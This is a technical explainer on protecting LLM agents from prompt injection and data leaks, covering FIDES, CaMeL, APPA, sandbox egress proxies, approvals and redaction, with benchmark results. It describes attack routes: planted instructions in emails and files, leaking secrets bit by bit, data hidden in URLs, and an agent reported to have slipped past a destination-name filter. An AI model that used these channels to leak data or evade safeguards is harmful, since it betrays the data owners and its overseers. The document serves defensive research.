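2. The assistant opens the ledger, which only Ana and Ben may read. The software stores it as a variable, and the model sees only a name such as "ledger-1".
3. The main model asks a second model to compare the prices in ledger-1 with the price list. This isolated model has no tools. The software stores its answer as "comparison-1", with the ledger's label.
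4. The software fills in comparison-1 when it displays the reply to Ana.
5. The supplier's email arrives, and the software stores its text as another variable.
6. Ana asks for a summary to go to the supplier. The main model writes it from a context that contains the price list and some names of variables.

The summary can't reveal a customer's price, because the model that wrote it never had one in its context. The session's label hasn't become more restrictive either, so the software allows the email. If the main model attached comparison-1 by mistake, the software would check that variable's label against the recipient, as the confidentiality policy requires, and block the email. The same variable could be sent to Ben, who is allowed to read the ledger.

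The isolated model still reads the ledger, so whoever runs it must be a permitted reader. A company that doesn't want its usual provider to have the ledger could run a smaller model on its own machines for this step. An attacker can also mislead the isolated model. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells it to return an empty summary. The attacker can't make the model send anything, but Ana might act on a false answer.

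Variables alone are enough only when the agent can choose its steps without knowing what the data contain. Let *T*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data are *d*. Costa and colleagues call the task data independent if

⋂ *T*(*d*) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection covers every possible *d*. In other words, at least one fixed sequence works whatever the data turn out to be. Sending Ben the comparison meets this condition. Ordering stock only if the largest customer has paid does not, because the right action depends on the ledger.

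### Answers of one bit

For tasks like the stock order, the main model can send the isolated model a narrow question and set the form of the answer in advance, such as yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. The software makes any other output impossible, and the main model may then read the answer.

An answer with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight categories carries at most three. Free text has no such limit. FIDES can record an answer's form in its label, so a company could let a session keep writing to outsiders after the main model has read a yes-or-no answer from the ledger, but not after it has read a paragraph.

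The limit also restricts what an attacker can put into the session. A planted instruction might change the isolated model's answer from "no" to "yes", but one bit can't carry a new instruction to the main model. Costa and colleagues think such an answer is unlikely to lead to a prompt injection. The changed answer could still trigger the wrong action, such as an order that Ana didn't want.

The number of bits is a poor measure of harm. Whether the company's largest customer has stopped paying is a single bit, but a supplier might find it more useful than the rest of the ledger. Bits also add up over several answers or visible actions. Suppose a customer's discount is a whole number from 0 to 63 per cent. The assistant asks whether it is at least 32, then halves the remaining range with each further question. Six one-bit answers give it the exact discount, because 2⁶ = 64. If it can pass all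 six answers to the supplier, for example through six visible actions, the supplier knows the discount too.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *The LLMbda Calculus* that anyone examining a FIDES session afterwards can't tell whether a short answer that the policy accepted was a harmless convenience or a leak. It would help to keep a running count of the bits that sessions have taken from each sensitive record and require approval once the count reaches a limit. The count has to carry over between sessions, or an attacker could reset it by starting a new one. *MNC* (2026), a protocol for limiting what agents tell one another, considers earlier messages when selecting what to disclose. In its experiments, this reduced cumulative leakage over repeated interactions.

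### Writing the whole program first

In CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, the main model writes a complete program before any tool runs, whereas in FIDES it chooses one step at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. The main model receives the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from a document, the interpreter asks an isolated model, which has no tools, and stores the answer as a variable. Each variable carries tags for its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks these tags before making a tool call.

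For Ana's comparison, the program would open the price list and the ledger, have the isolated model compare them, and show her the result. Another program would email the price list to the supplier. The main model would write both programs without reading any document. If someone had wrongly labelled the ledger as public, FIDES would add it to the main model's context. CaMeL would still keep it out of that context, but its interpreter would let a program send the ledger to the supplier.

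Separating the program from the data stops an attacker from adding steps, but the attacker can still change the values those steps use. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a program that looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message. A hostile post in the channel could make the isolated model return a different address, and the message would go to the wrong person. CaMeL relies on its tags and policies to prevent this.

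The tags also have weaknesses. Suppose a program sets a public note to "paid" and changes it to "unpaid" if the ledger shows a debt. When there is no debt, the interpreter skips the change and never marks the note as secret, although the note now reveals that the customer has paid. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL misses such leaks, a problem Denning described in the 1970s. They also found that whether CaMeL's policy refuses a program can depend on a secret, and that software outside the tracking system reruns refused programs. An attacker who could exploit these reruns might extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

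Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on 16 of AgentDojo's banking tasks, pairing each with nine attacks to make 144 pairs. In 97 pairs, the attack needed an action that the program for the user's task would never contain, so writing the program first generally defeats it without any policy. The other 47 pairs are a better test of the policies. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5 per cent of the tasks when there was no attack, about half as many as with policies off. Their own agent avoided that drop by letting the main model mark chosen data as trusted, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

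This design doesn't suit tasks whose steps are set out in the untrusted data, because, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out, the main model can't plan them. For example, one of the banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. With policies off, CaMeL's main model wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool. This let the file's author control the agent again, and two attacks succeeded.

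Delay is a smaller problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls and that reviewing ten emails can take more than ten seconds. Customers in a live chat might not accept that wait, but Ana probably would for a price comparison.

### Disposable copies of a session

APPA, the system for controlling tool calls described earlier, lets an ordinary agent create a child branch when it needs one. The child is a copy of the session, with the conversation so far and the session's current label. The child can open the ledger, which tightens only its own label. Before the child reads anything, the parent session fixes the form of the value that the child must return. The software checks the child's answer against that form, passes the value to the parent, and discards the rest of the child's conversation.

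The form may contain yes-or-no answers, numbers within a fixed range, choices from a fixed list, and limited collections of these, but no free text. Ana's assistant might ask for a number from 0 to 500 giving how many customers pay less than the list price. The child session reads the ledger and returns 212, and the parent session continues without names or prices in its context.

The form doesn't guarantee that the answer is true or that the ledger stays confidential. A child that reads a planted instruction can return 0 instead of 212, because both values fit, and 212 is still a fact from the ledger. A form that allows a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 255 has room for 800 bits, enough to encode 100 characters copied from the ledger. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore let the company decide in advance which label a returned value gets. If the company hasn't decided, the value keeps the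 child's label, and accepting it tightens the parent's label as if the parent had read the ledger.

Discarding a child branch doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. Child branches also require the software running the agent to control what enters each model's context, so a company that can only filter the traffic between an agent and its tools could use APPA's checks on calls but not its child branches.

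A child branch helps only if it starts before the parent session reads the ledger. Once the ledger is in Ana's session, any child inherits it along with its label, so the child can't write to the supplier either. Kravchenko and colleagues require this inheritance because a child with a clean label would let the agent easily bypass the label check. A fresh session can still help after the old one has read the ledger, but it lacks everything useful from the old session, and anything Ana copies across from the ledger arrives without the right label.

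### What each design prevents Ana from doing

The following table assumes that each system enforces its confidentiality rules and that all labels are correct.

| Ana's request | FIDES | CaMeL | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the public price list to the supplier | Works | Works | Works |
| Email Ben a comparison with customers' prices | Works, with a variable | Works, with a variable | Works if the child sends the email |
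| Order stock from the supplier if the largest customer has paid | Works if the company accepts a one-bit answer | Refused, because the order depends on the ledger | Works if the company lets a yes-or-no answer return without the ledger's label |
| Find anything odd in the ledger and deal with it | The main model has to read the ledger and then can't write to the supplier | Impossible unless the program covers every case in advance | The child can investigate, but its report has to fit the form |
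| Do whatever the supplier's email asks | Only as a choice from a fixed list | Only if the program already has a branch for it | Only as a choice from a fixed list |
| Tell the supplier what a customer pays | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The last request would need an approved exception under any of these designs. Losing the open-ended requests matters more, because people often want an agent when they can't list the steps themselves. How much a company loses depends on its work. Costa and colleagues judged that the agent has to look at some data before choosing its steps in 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10 per cent of its travel tasks, and more than 40 per cent of its banking and Slack tasks.

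When Ana wants her assistant to look for anything odd in the ledger, it is probably better for the main model to read it in a session with no tools that can send data out. She can then read the findings herself and start another session to send any messages that are needed.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 36 attack goals. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its policy checks off and to zero with them on. An ordinary agent with the same label checks but no variables also stopped every attack. However, the variables let the agent complete more tasks while the checks are on.

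The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages give each of the four areas equal weight.

| Model and protection | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, label checks only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
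| o1, none | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, label checks only | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

FIDES completed more tasks than label checks alone in every category except travel. The policies allowed many travel tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding that text brought little benefit and gave the model more chances to make mistakes. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, handled variables much better than GPT-4o. With o1 and no policy checks, FIDES completed 77.6 per cent of tasks on average. Using variables therefore lowered the completion rate by about 6 percentage points, and enforcing the policies lowered it by another 17.

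The agent completed some tasks only by guessing correctly. In one, the user asked it to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions but not their amounts. The agent decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without asking about the description. A model that can't see a value may guess instead of asking for it, so users need to know which parts of an answer the agent has checked.

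For data loss, the main limitation is that the test hid data in variables only when the data's trust label was stricter than the session's, never because the data were confidential. A trusted ledger would therefore have gone straight into the main model's context, and the mixed policy described earlier would have let the assistant email it to the supplier. Costa and colleagues also left the fixed answer forms out of the tested planner because they found them unnecessary for most of the tasks. The results are good evidence about prompt injection with the models of the time, but they provide no evidence about accidental disclosure or the one-bit limit.

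AgentDojo's attacks have also become easy for current models to resist. Kravchenko and colleagues report that none succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna in 160 office runs without any protection, compared with a 31 per cent success rate against GPT-4o. Stopping every AgentDojo attack would therefore now be little evidence that a new system works.

### APPA's 1,320 episodes

Kravchenko and colleagues therefore tested APPA in 2026 on two other benchmarks. The first, AgentThreatBench, is an existing set of 24 tasks, eight of which involve data exfiltration. The researchers wrote the second, Bench-Corp, which contains 20 office scenarios, including one in which the agent must send each employee only their own performance review. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and ran every task five times under ordinary instructions and five times under instructions that encouraged the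 model to obey text in documents.

No attack succeeded in APPA's 1,320 protected episodes. Depending on the model and the instructions, agents completed 64.2 to 76.7 per cent of the tasks on AgentThreatBench and 87 to 91 per cent on Bench-Corp. Without protection, attacks on AgentThreatBench succeeded in 40.0 to 69.2 per cent of episodes under the instructions that encouraged obedience.

APPA reduced task completion by 14 to 28 percentage points on AgentThreatBench. On Bench-Corp, the loss was never more than 4 points, and DeepSeek did slightly better with APPA under ordinary instructions. Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp alongside APPA, so AgentThreatBench is probably the better guide to how APPA would perform on tasks its designers didn't choose.

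Removing the child branches from the Luna agent reduced its task completion on Bench-Corp from 88.0 per cent to 56.5 per cent, and still no attack succeeded. As in FIDES, the checks stop the attacks, and isolating the data lets the agent complete more tasks despite the checks.

Attacks succeeded in 26 to 35 per cent of Bench-Corp episodes against two versions of FIDES. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several rules that the scenarios tested, such as which exact recipient may receive a document. The comparison therefore shows how much the result depends on the policies that a company writes, and doesn't show that the design of FIDES is weaker.

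As with the 720 attempts against auto mode, zero successes is compatible with a success rate above zero. If the episodes are independent, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)¹³²⁰ = 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1320) ≈ 0.0023,

or about 0.2 per cent. At that rate, a company that faced 10,000 attacks of the same kind could expect about 23 to succeed.

Because the episodes repeat only 44 tasks, the limit could be as high as about 6.6 per cent. Both figures apply only to attacks like those in the benchmarks, which the researchers had fixed in advance. An attacker who knew about APPA might instead look for a tool with a wrong description, or for a form that lets too much through.

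## Restricting where a session can send data

Egress control limits which destinations a session may reach, using rules enforced outside the model. It is a further safeguard that doesn't depend on APPA, which can fail if someone has described a tool wrongly, or on a monitor, which can misjudge an email. If the rules don't allow a connection to an attacker's server, the agent can't send the ledger there, even if the model has badly misread its instructions.

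Rules that restrict where a session can send data work well against unknown recipients. They are much harder to write when the agent has to use a destination that people who shouldn't see the data can also read, such as a shared code repository or a supplier's inbox.

### A sandbox with one way out

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the programs inside it can reach on the computer and the network. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents, gives each sandbox a separate network whose only exit is a proxy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, a program that ignores its proxy settings still can't connect to anything except the proxy. This matters because an agent can write and run its own programs, which may not follow the settings.

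The proxy allows only connections that a rule permits. Each rule names a destination, a port (a numbered channel on the receiving machine) and the programs that may use it. For example, Ana's company could let its ordering program connect to the supplier's website, but not a general download tool in the same sandbox. The proxy also takes a fingerprint of each program's file on first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes. A rule that accepts every program removes this protection.

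Once the proxy accepts a connection, a program can send anything through it unless the proxy also reads the traffic. An administrator can have the proxy check each web request's method, which distinguishes fetching from sending, and its path, the part of the address after the server's name. In an example from NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, an agent may read anything on GitHub that its account can read. It may change anything in one project, but the only changes it may make in another are creating and editing issues, which are entries in the project's discussion list.

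| What the proxy checks | What it can refuse | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Destination and program | A connection to an unlisted server | Anything, to a listed server |
| Method and path | A change to the wrong project | Data in the text of a permitted issue |
| Values in the web address | A search term that doesn't fit a set pattern | Data that fits the pattern |

A read-only rule protects the destination more than it prevents leaks, because fetching a page sends the page's URL to the server, and the URL can contain a customer's price.

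Two settings can weaken these checks. By default, the proxy logs violations of the method and path rules but still forwards the traffic. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to find mistakes in the rules, then switching to blocking. If a company forgets to switch, the proxy will log a leak but won't stop it. An administrator can also turn off decryption for a destination that doesn't work with it, but without decryption the proxy can't check methods or paths there.

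### Restricted modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a similar design in Claude Code. Shell commands run in a sandbox, and their traffic goes through a proxy outside it. The proxy initially allows no domains (site names such as github.com), and Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs one. An administrator can set Claude Code to refuse new domains automatically instead, which is safer for privileged data because it doesn't depend on the user's attention.

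The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's file tools and any connected services follow separate permission rules, so the agent could still email the ledger through a mail connector even if a company blocked every domain. By default, commands may also read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold access keys, and they inherit its environment variables. NordLayer's coding assistant exposed passwords from those two sources. An administrator can block access to the key files and have Claude Code remove some credentials from the environment variables.

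If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without the sandbox. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may request approval to rerun it outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and should do so for sessions that handle privileged data.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode removes tools instead of filtering their traffic. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a setting for a small group of users, such as executives, who face advanced threats. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also disables Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and ChatGPT cannot display images in its replies. ShadowLeak ran through Deep Research, so these limits would have closed that route.

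OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that data could still leave through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features while the mode is on. The mode doesn't change memory or the sharing of conversations, and it doesn't apply to Codex, where developers set the permitted domains and methods separately. A user can also turn it off for a single chat. If Ana did so after uploading the ledger, she would unblock the routes the mode had closed while the ledger was still in the context.

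### Web addresses and email recipients

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. An agent that composes its own addresses can therefore leak ledger data by including it in an address it requests.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses returned by a trusted source, not ones it has built itself. OpenAI applies a similar test in ChatGPT, which, according to AINews, automatically loads an address only if an independent index has already recorded it on the public web. An address containing a customer's discount would almost certainly not be in the index, so the user would see a warning.

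An agent's choice between recorded addresses can still reveal a little information, as can its choice of an answer from a fixed list. If an outsider can see which of 1,000 pages the agent opened, each visit reveals at most about 10 bits. Using stored copies of the pages removes this channel as well, because the website receives no request.

For email, the sending tool can hold a list of permitted recipients. It has to check everyone copied on the message and look up a mailing list's members each time, since they change. Kravchenko and colleagues test this in an office scenario where the user asks the agent to send a project document first to a steering committee and then to the whole finance department. They let a company register trusted programs that look up a document's readers and a group's current members, so that APPA can compare the two before each email.

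A single list of approved recipients for all data would have stopped a stranger from receiving the ledger. It would not protect Ana's company if the ledger were emailed to the supplier, because he has to be on the list.

### When outsiders can read an allowed destination

NVIDIA warns that each allowed endpoint is "a potential data exfiltration path". The rule on permitted readers shows when it becomes a real one. Let *D* be the set of destinations that a session may reach, and let *R*(*d*) be everyone who can read what arrives at destination *d*. For data with permitted readers *S*, the list of destinations is enough protection on its own only if

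*R*(*d*) ⊆ *S* for every *d* in *D*.

A server's name is a poor guide to *R*(*d*). Anthropic warns against allowing domains as broad as github.com, which holds both companies' private code and public projects. A path rule can limit the agent to one project, but if that project is public or an outside contractor can open it, the proxy will still let the agent send ledger data to an outsider. The readers can also change while the address stays the same, for example when someone makes a private project public. A company should therefore allow the narrowest destination whose readers it controls, and check regularly who those readers are.

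A mail relay, which is a server that forwards email to any recipient, is harder to restrict. Every message goes to the relay first, so the destination the proxy checks is the same whether the recipient is Ben or an attacker. OpenShell's method and path rules apply to web traffic, so for ordinary mail traffic the proxy would check only the destination and program, not the content. Allowing the relay therefore lets the agent email anyone. It is better to leave the relay off the list and give the agent a mail tool outside the sandbox that can check the recipients before sending. The same applies to other services that pass data on, such as chat and file transfer.

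The model provider is also an allowed destination with many readers, as the Cowork vulnerability showed. OpenShell reduces this risk by sending the agent's model requests through a separate route, where software outside the sandbox adds the company's access key. NVIDIA advises administrators not to also list the provider's address as an ordinary destination, because the agent could then send requests there with a different key.

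OpenAI ranks app actions for administrators mainly by who can see the result. It advises against write actions with broad or uncertain visibility, even in trusted apps. If only trusted people can see the effect, administrators may allow the action with caution. Visibility is the right criterion, but people can easily misjudge it. In the ServiceNow test, for example, an administrator might well have considered the attacker's ticket private because it was inside the company's own system.

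A filter also has to control the actual connection, because the destination name that a program supplies may not match where its traffic goes. OpenAI reported that in September 2026 one of its agents got past a filter that relied on destination names. Claude Code's built-in proxy also decides by the supplied name and doesn't decrypt the traffic, and Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox could reach servers that aren't on the list of allowed destinations. For companies that need a stronger guarantee, Anthropic recommends a custom proxy that decrypts traffic.

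A sounder design blocks every route out of the session, including DNS, except the proxy. The proxy looks up the hostname itself, checks the resulting address, and decrypts the request to read it. OpenShell does most of this by default, but it checks individual requests only where the administrator has configured it to.

### Closing the network after a privileged read

Many sessions need web access before they need to read the ledger. A company can leave the network open until a session first reads privileged data and then close it, as the Rule of Two's one-way switch allows. A sensitivity attribute like the one in Microsoft's toolkit can trigger the change.

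OpenShell has the necessary controls. According to NVIDIA, an administrator can change the network rules while a sandbox is running, but the file rules are fixed when it starts. If the ledger were in a folder that the sandbox could read, any program inside could open it while the network was still open, and no tool call would alert the monitor, so a tool outside the sandbox should supply the ledger.

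New network rules apply to the next connection and to the next web request that the proxy reads. They do not interrupt a raw stream that is already open, such as a connection that the proxy passes on without decrypting. A safe order is therefore:

1. The tool receives the request for the ledger and holds back the result.
2. The monitor replaces the network rules and waits for confirmation that they are in force.
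3. It stops any program that still has an open stream.
4. The tool returns the ledger to the agent.

If the tool returned the ledger before the network rules changed, a program the agent had started earlier might be able to send the data out in the meantime. The company also has to prevent an operator from casually approving a new destination afterwards, because that would reopen the network while the ledger is in the agent's context.

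The alternative is a fixed limit that applies from the first step.

| | Fixed limit | Closing after a read |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first privileged read | The agent can reach only a short list of destinations | The agent can use the web more freely |
| After it | The same list applies | The agent can reach nothing, or a shorter list |
| If the monitor misses the read | The limit still applies | The network stays open |
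| Work lost | Every call to an unlisted destination | Only the calls that come after the read |

Suppose a session needs eight web pages that are not on the short list, and the assistant opens six of them before it reads the ledger. A fixed limit blocks all eight, while closing the network after the read blocks two. If the assistant reads the ledger first, both approaches block all eight. Closing the network after the read therefore saves more work, compared with a fixed limit, when agents read privileged data later in the session.

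Leaving the network open until a privileged read weakens security, because the network closes only if the monitor recognises the read. If the monitor missed 2 per cent of privileged reads, about 20 of 1,000 sessions with one such read each would continue with an open network. Passwords in environment variables are especially easy to miss, since a program can read them without calling a tool. The agent can also take in planted instructions while the network is open. After the network closes, the agent can't follow them to send the ledger anywhere, but they can still lead it to distort the answer Ana receives or leave a note for a later session.

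A fixed limit on where a session can send data takes more upkeep than closing the network after a read. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Staff who keep running into a short list of allowed destinations will ask for additions, and each addition permanently gives the session another place to send data. The fixed limit still seems worth the trouble for payroll and passwords, because the company knows in advance that the session will read them. Closing the network after a read is better for research tasks that may or may not involve a confidential file.

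### Approving one exact call

With the network closed, Ana's assistant can't email the supplier, even to send only list prices. A release, which the technical literature calls declassification, is an authorised exception that lets labelled data go to a reader whom the label would exclude. A system without releases loses a lot of useful work. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed the list of possible remedies that APPA gives an agent after a refusal, the agent completed 35 per cent of their office tasks instead of 88 per cent.

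In APPA, the approver can be a fixed rule, a person or a second model. The company gives each approver a mandate beforehand that limits which recipients it can approve and which other exceptions it can grant. The agent can't extend a mandate or forge an approval. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that even an attacker who controls everything the model reads can obtain only exceptions that some mandate permits. An approver may still make a mistake within its mandate, so mandates should be narrow.

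A good approver for the ledger is someone who is already allowed to read it and didn't request the email. If Ana approved her own requests, the approval step wouldn't stop a dishonest user, and an honest user might miss the same problem twice. APPA can also require several people to approve a single call, which would suit a payroll file.

Whoever approves an outgoing request needs to see the data as well as the destination. When NVIDIA's OpenShell blocks a connection, it shows the operator which program made the request and which server and port it tried to reach. That is enough to decide whether an agent may download a software library, but not to tell whether the request contains a customer's price. OpenAI's Safe Url, a safeguard in ChatGPT, detects when information from the conversation would go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation,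 or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way.

For an email, the approver needs to see the full text and attachments, every recipient, and a list of the privileged documents the session has read. The list helps the approver recognise paraphrased material from those documents. If the software can't display the content in readable form, as with an encrypted archive, it should refuse the call, because the approver would be guessing.

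APPA enforces the rule that an approval covers only one exact call. The software writes out the call in full, and the approver decides on that version. The software then records the approval and sends the message in a single step, and the assistant can't use the approval again. This prevents an attacker from getting approval for a harmless email and then substituting another.

Approving an email leaves the session's label unchanged, because the ledger is still in the context. Suppose Ben approves an email of list prices to the supplier. If this added the supplier to the session's permitted readers, the assistant could send the supplier the whole ledger in its next email without another check.

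When an operator approves a destination in OpenShell, it becomes part of the sandbox's rules until someone destroys the sandbox. If Ana's company approved the supplier's upload page so that the assistant could deliver a price list, the assistant could upload the ledger there an hour later. NVIDIA warns about this lasting effect and recommends approvals for exploratory work. They are reasonable for sites that the agent only downloads from, but a poor way to release privileged data.

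### Tired people and automated approvers

Approving every call separately worsens approval fatigue because it produces more requests. In the comparison described earlier, the testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts increased, while Hyrax notes that the rate at which Claude Code's auto mode classifier stopped them stayed flat.

It might seem safest to have a person check everything that the classifier allows. If their mistakes were independent, a classifier that stops 89 per cent and a person who stops 13.6 per cent, as in that comparison, would together stop

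1 − (1 − 0.89)(1 − 0.136) ≈ 90.5 per cent

of the dangerous commands, only 1.5 percentage points more than the classifier alone. With a person who has already seen 50 prompts, the figure falls to about 89.6 per cent. A tired reviewer adds almost nothing.

Those results come from shell commands, many of which are hard to read. A person who reviews one finished email a day would probably do better. But none of these figures measures how well people judge releases of confidential data, and Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue to future work.

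Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It also reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though that difference may partly reflect who chose to use the feature. Anthropic has made auto mode the default on several plans, but according to Hyrax, Enterprise customers still have to turn it on.

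An automated approver also makes mistakes, as auto mode's miss rates showed, and it can make the same one in every session. A model that reads a draft might also follow an instruction hidden in it. A company can limit the consequences by letting the model approve only what goes to colleagues and having a person approve anything that goes to outsiders.

One sensible approach, from UT Austin teaching slides, is to decide in advance which approval prompts must never become routine. The agent can read files inside the project and make reversible edits without asking. Uploads, published comments and other actions that reach beyond the machine always need approval or are blocked at the network level. Egress control makes this practical because an agent that can't connect to outside systems needs far fewer approvals for local actions.

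### Redaction before sending

Redaction removes sensitive details from a message before it is sent. Unlike masking, which hides fields before the model reads them, redaction lets the assistant work with the real names and prices first. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' scenarios, the agent looks up a new employee's "onboarding buddy" in a confidential personnel file and has to email that name without including any other personal details.

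APPA lets a company register a redaction program, which Kravchenko and colleagues call a sanitizer. The company decides in advance which labels the program may accept and which label its output receives. If the output's label includes the recipient, the redacted text can go out without a separate approval. The program handles every message the same way, without fatigue. But APPA assumes that the program works correctly, so its result of zero observed attacks doesn't measure how often a redactor misses a name or a price.

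Like the pattern-based filters described earlier, a redactor can remove account numbers reliably and still miss a description that identifies a customer.

Several harmless messages can also reveal a secret together. Suppose Ana's company tells the supplier in May that its 40 customers pay on average 9.00 per cent below list price. In June, after one new customer has joined and nothing else has changed, it reports an average of 9.20 per cent for 41 customers. The supplier can calculate the new customer's discount:

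41 × 9.20 − 40 × 9.00 = 17.2 per cent.

Neither message names anyone, so a redactor would probably let both through. If the company rounded both averages to 9 per cent, the new customer's discount could be anything from 0 to nearly 50 per cent. An approver who saw only the June message would have no reason to insist on rounding, so the approval request should also show what the recipient has already received.

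Redaction and approval work best in that order. The program removes the obvious details, which leaves the approver less to check, and the approver looks for what the remaining text implies. The approver must see the redacted version, because that is what the supplier will receive.

### Ben approves the summary

Ana's assistant has now read the price list, the ledger and the supplier's email, and she asks it to send the supplier a summary. The draft gives the list prices, one customer's name and discount, and a remark that a single buyer accounts for most of the demand. The redaction program removes the name and the discount. Ana's company doesn't trust the program enough to send its output to outsiders unchecked, so the label stays the same and the software holds the email.

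Ben has a mandate to release summaries of the ledger to suppliers. But he didn't receive the supplier's email, so the session's label now permits only Ana, and showing him the draft is itself an exception. Ana received the email and may share it with colleagues under the company's rules. She approves showing Ben this draft.

Ben sees the exact text, the supplier's address, the three documents the session has read, and the places where the program removed something. He rejects the draft because the supplier could guess who the large buyer is. The assistant writes a new version with only list prices. Because the text is different, Ana has to approve showing it to Ben, and Ben has to approve sending it. His mandate also has to cover sessions that have read untrusted text.

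The software sends only the approved text to the supplier. This one email required four decisions, which is acceptable for an occasional summary but would soon tire Ana and Ben if it happened every hour. A fresh session with only the price list would have required none. The old session's label still permits only Ana, so when she asks the assistant to send the supplier a short thank-you note, the software holds that message too.
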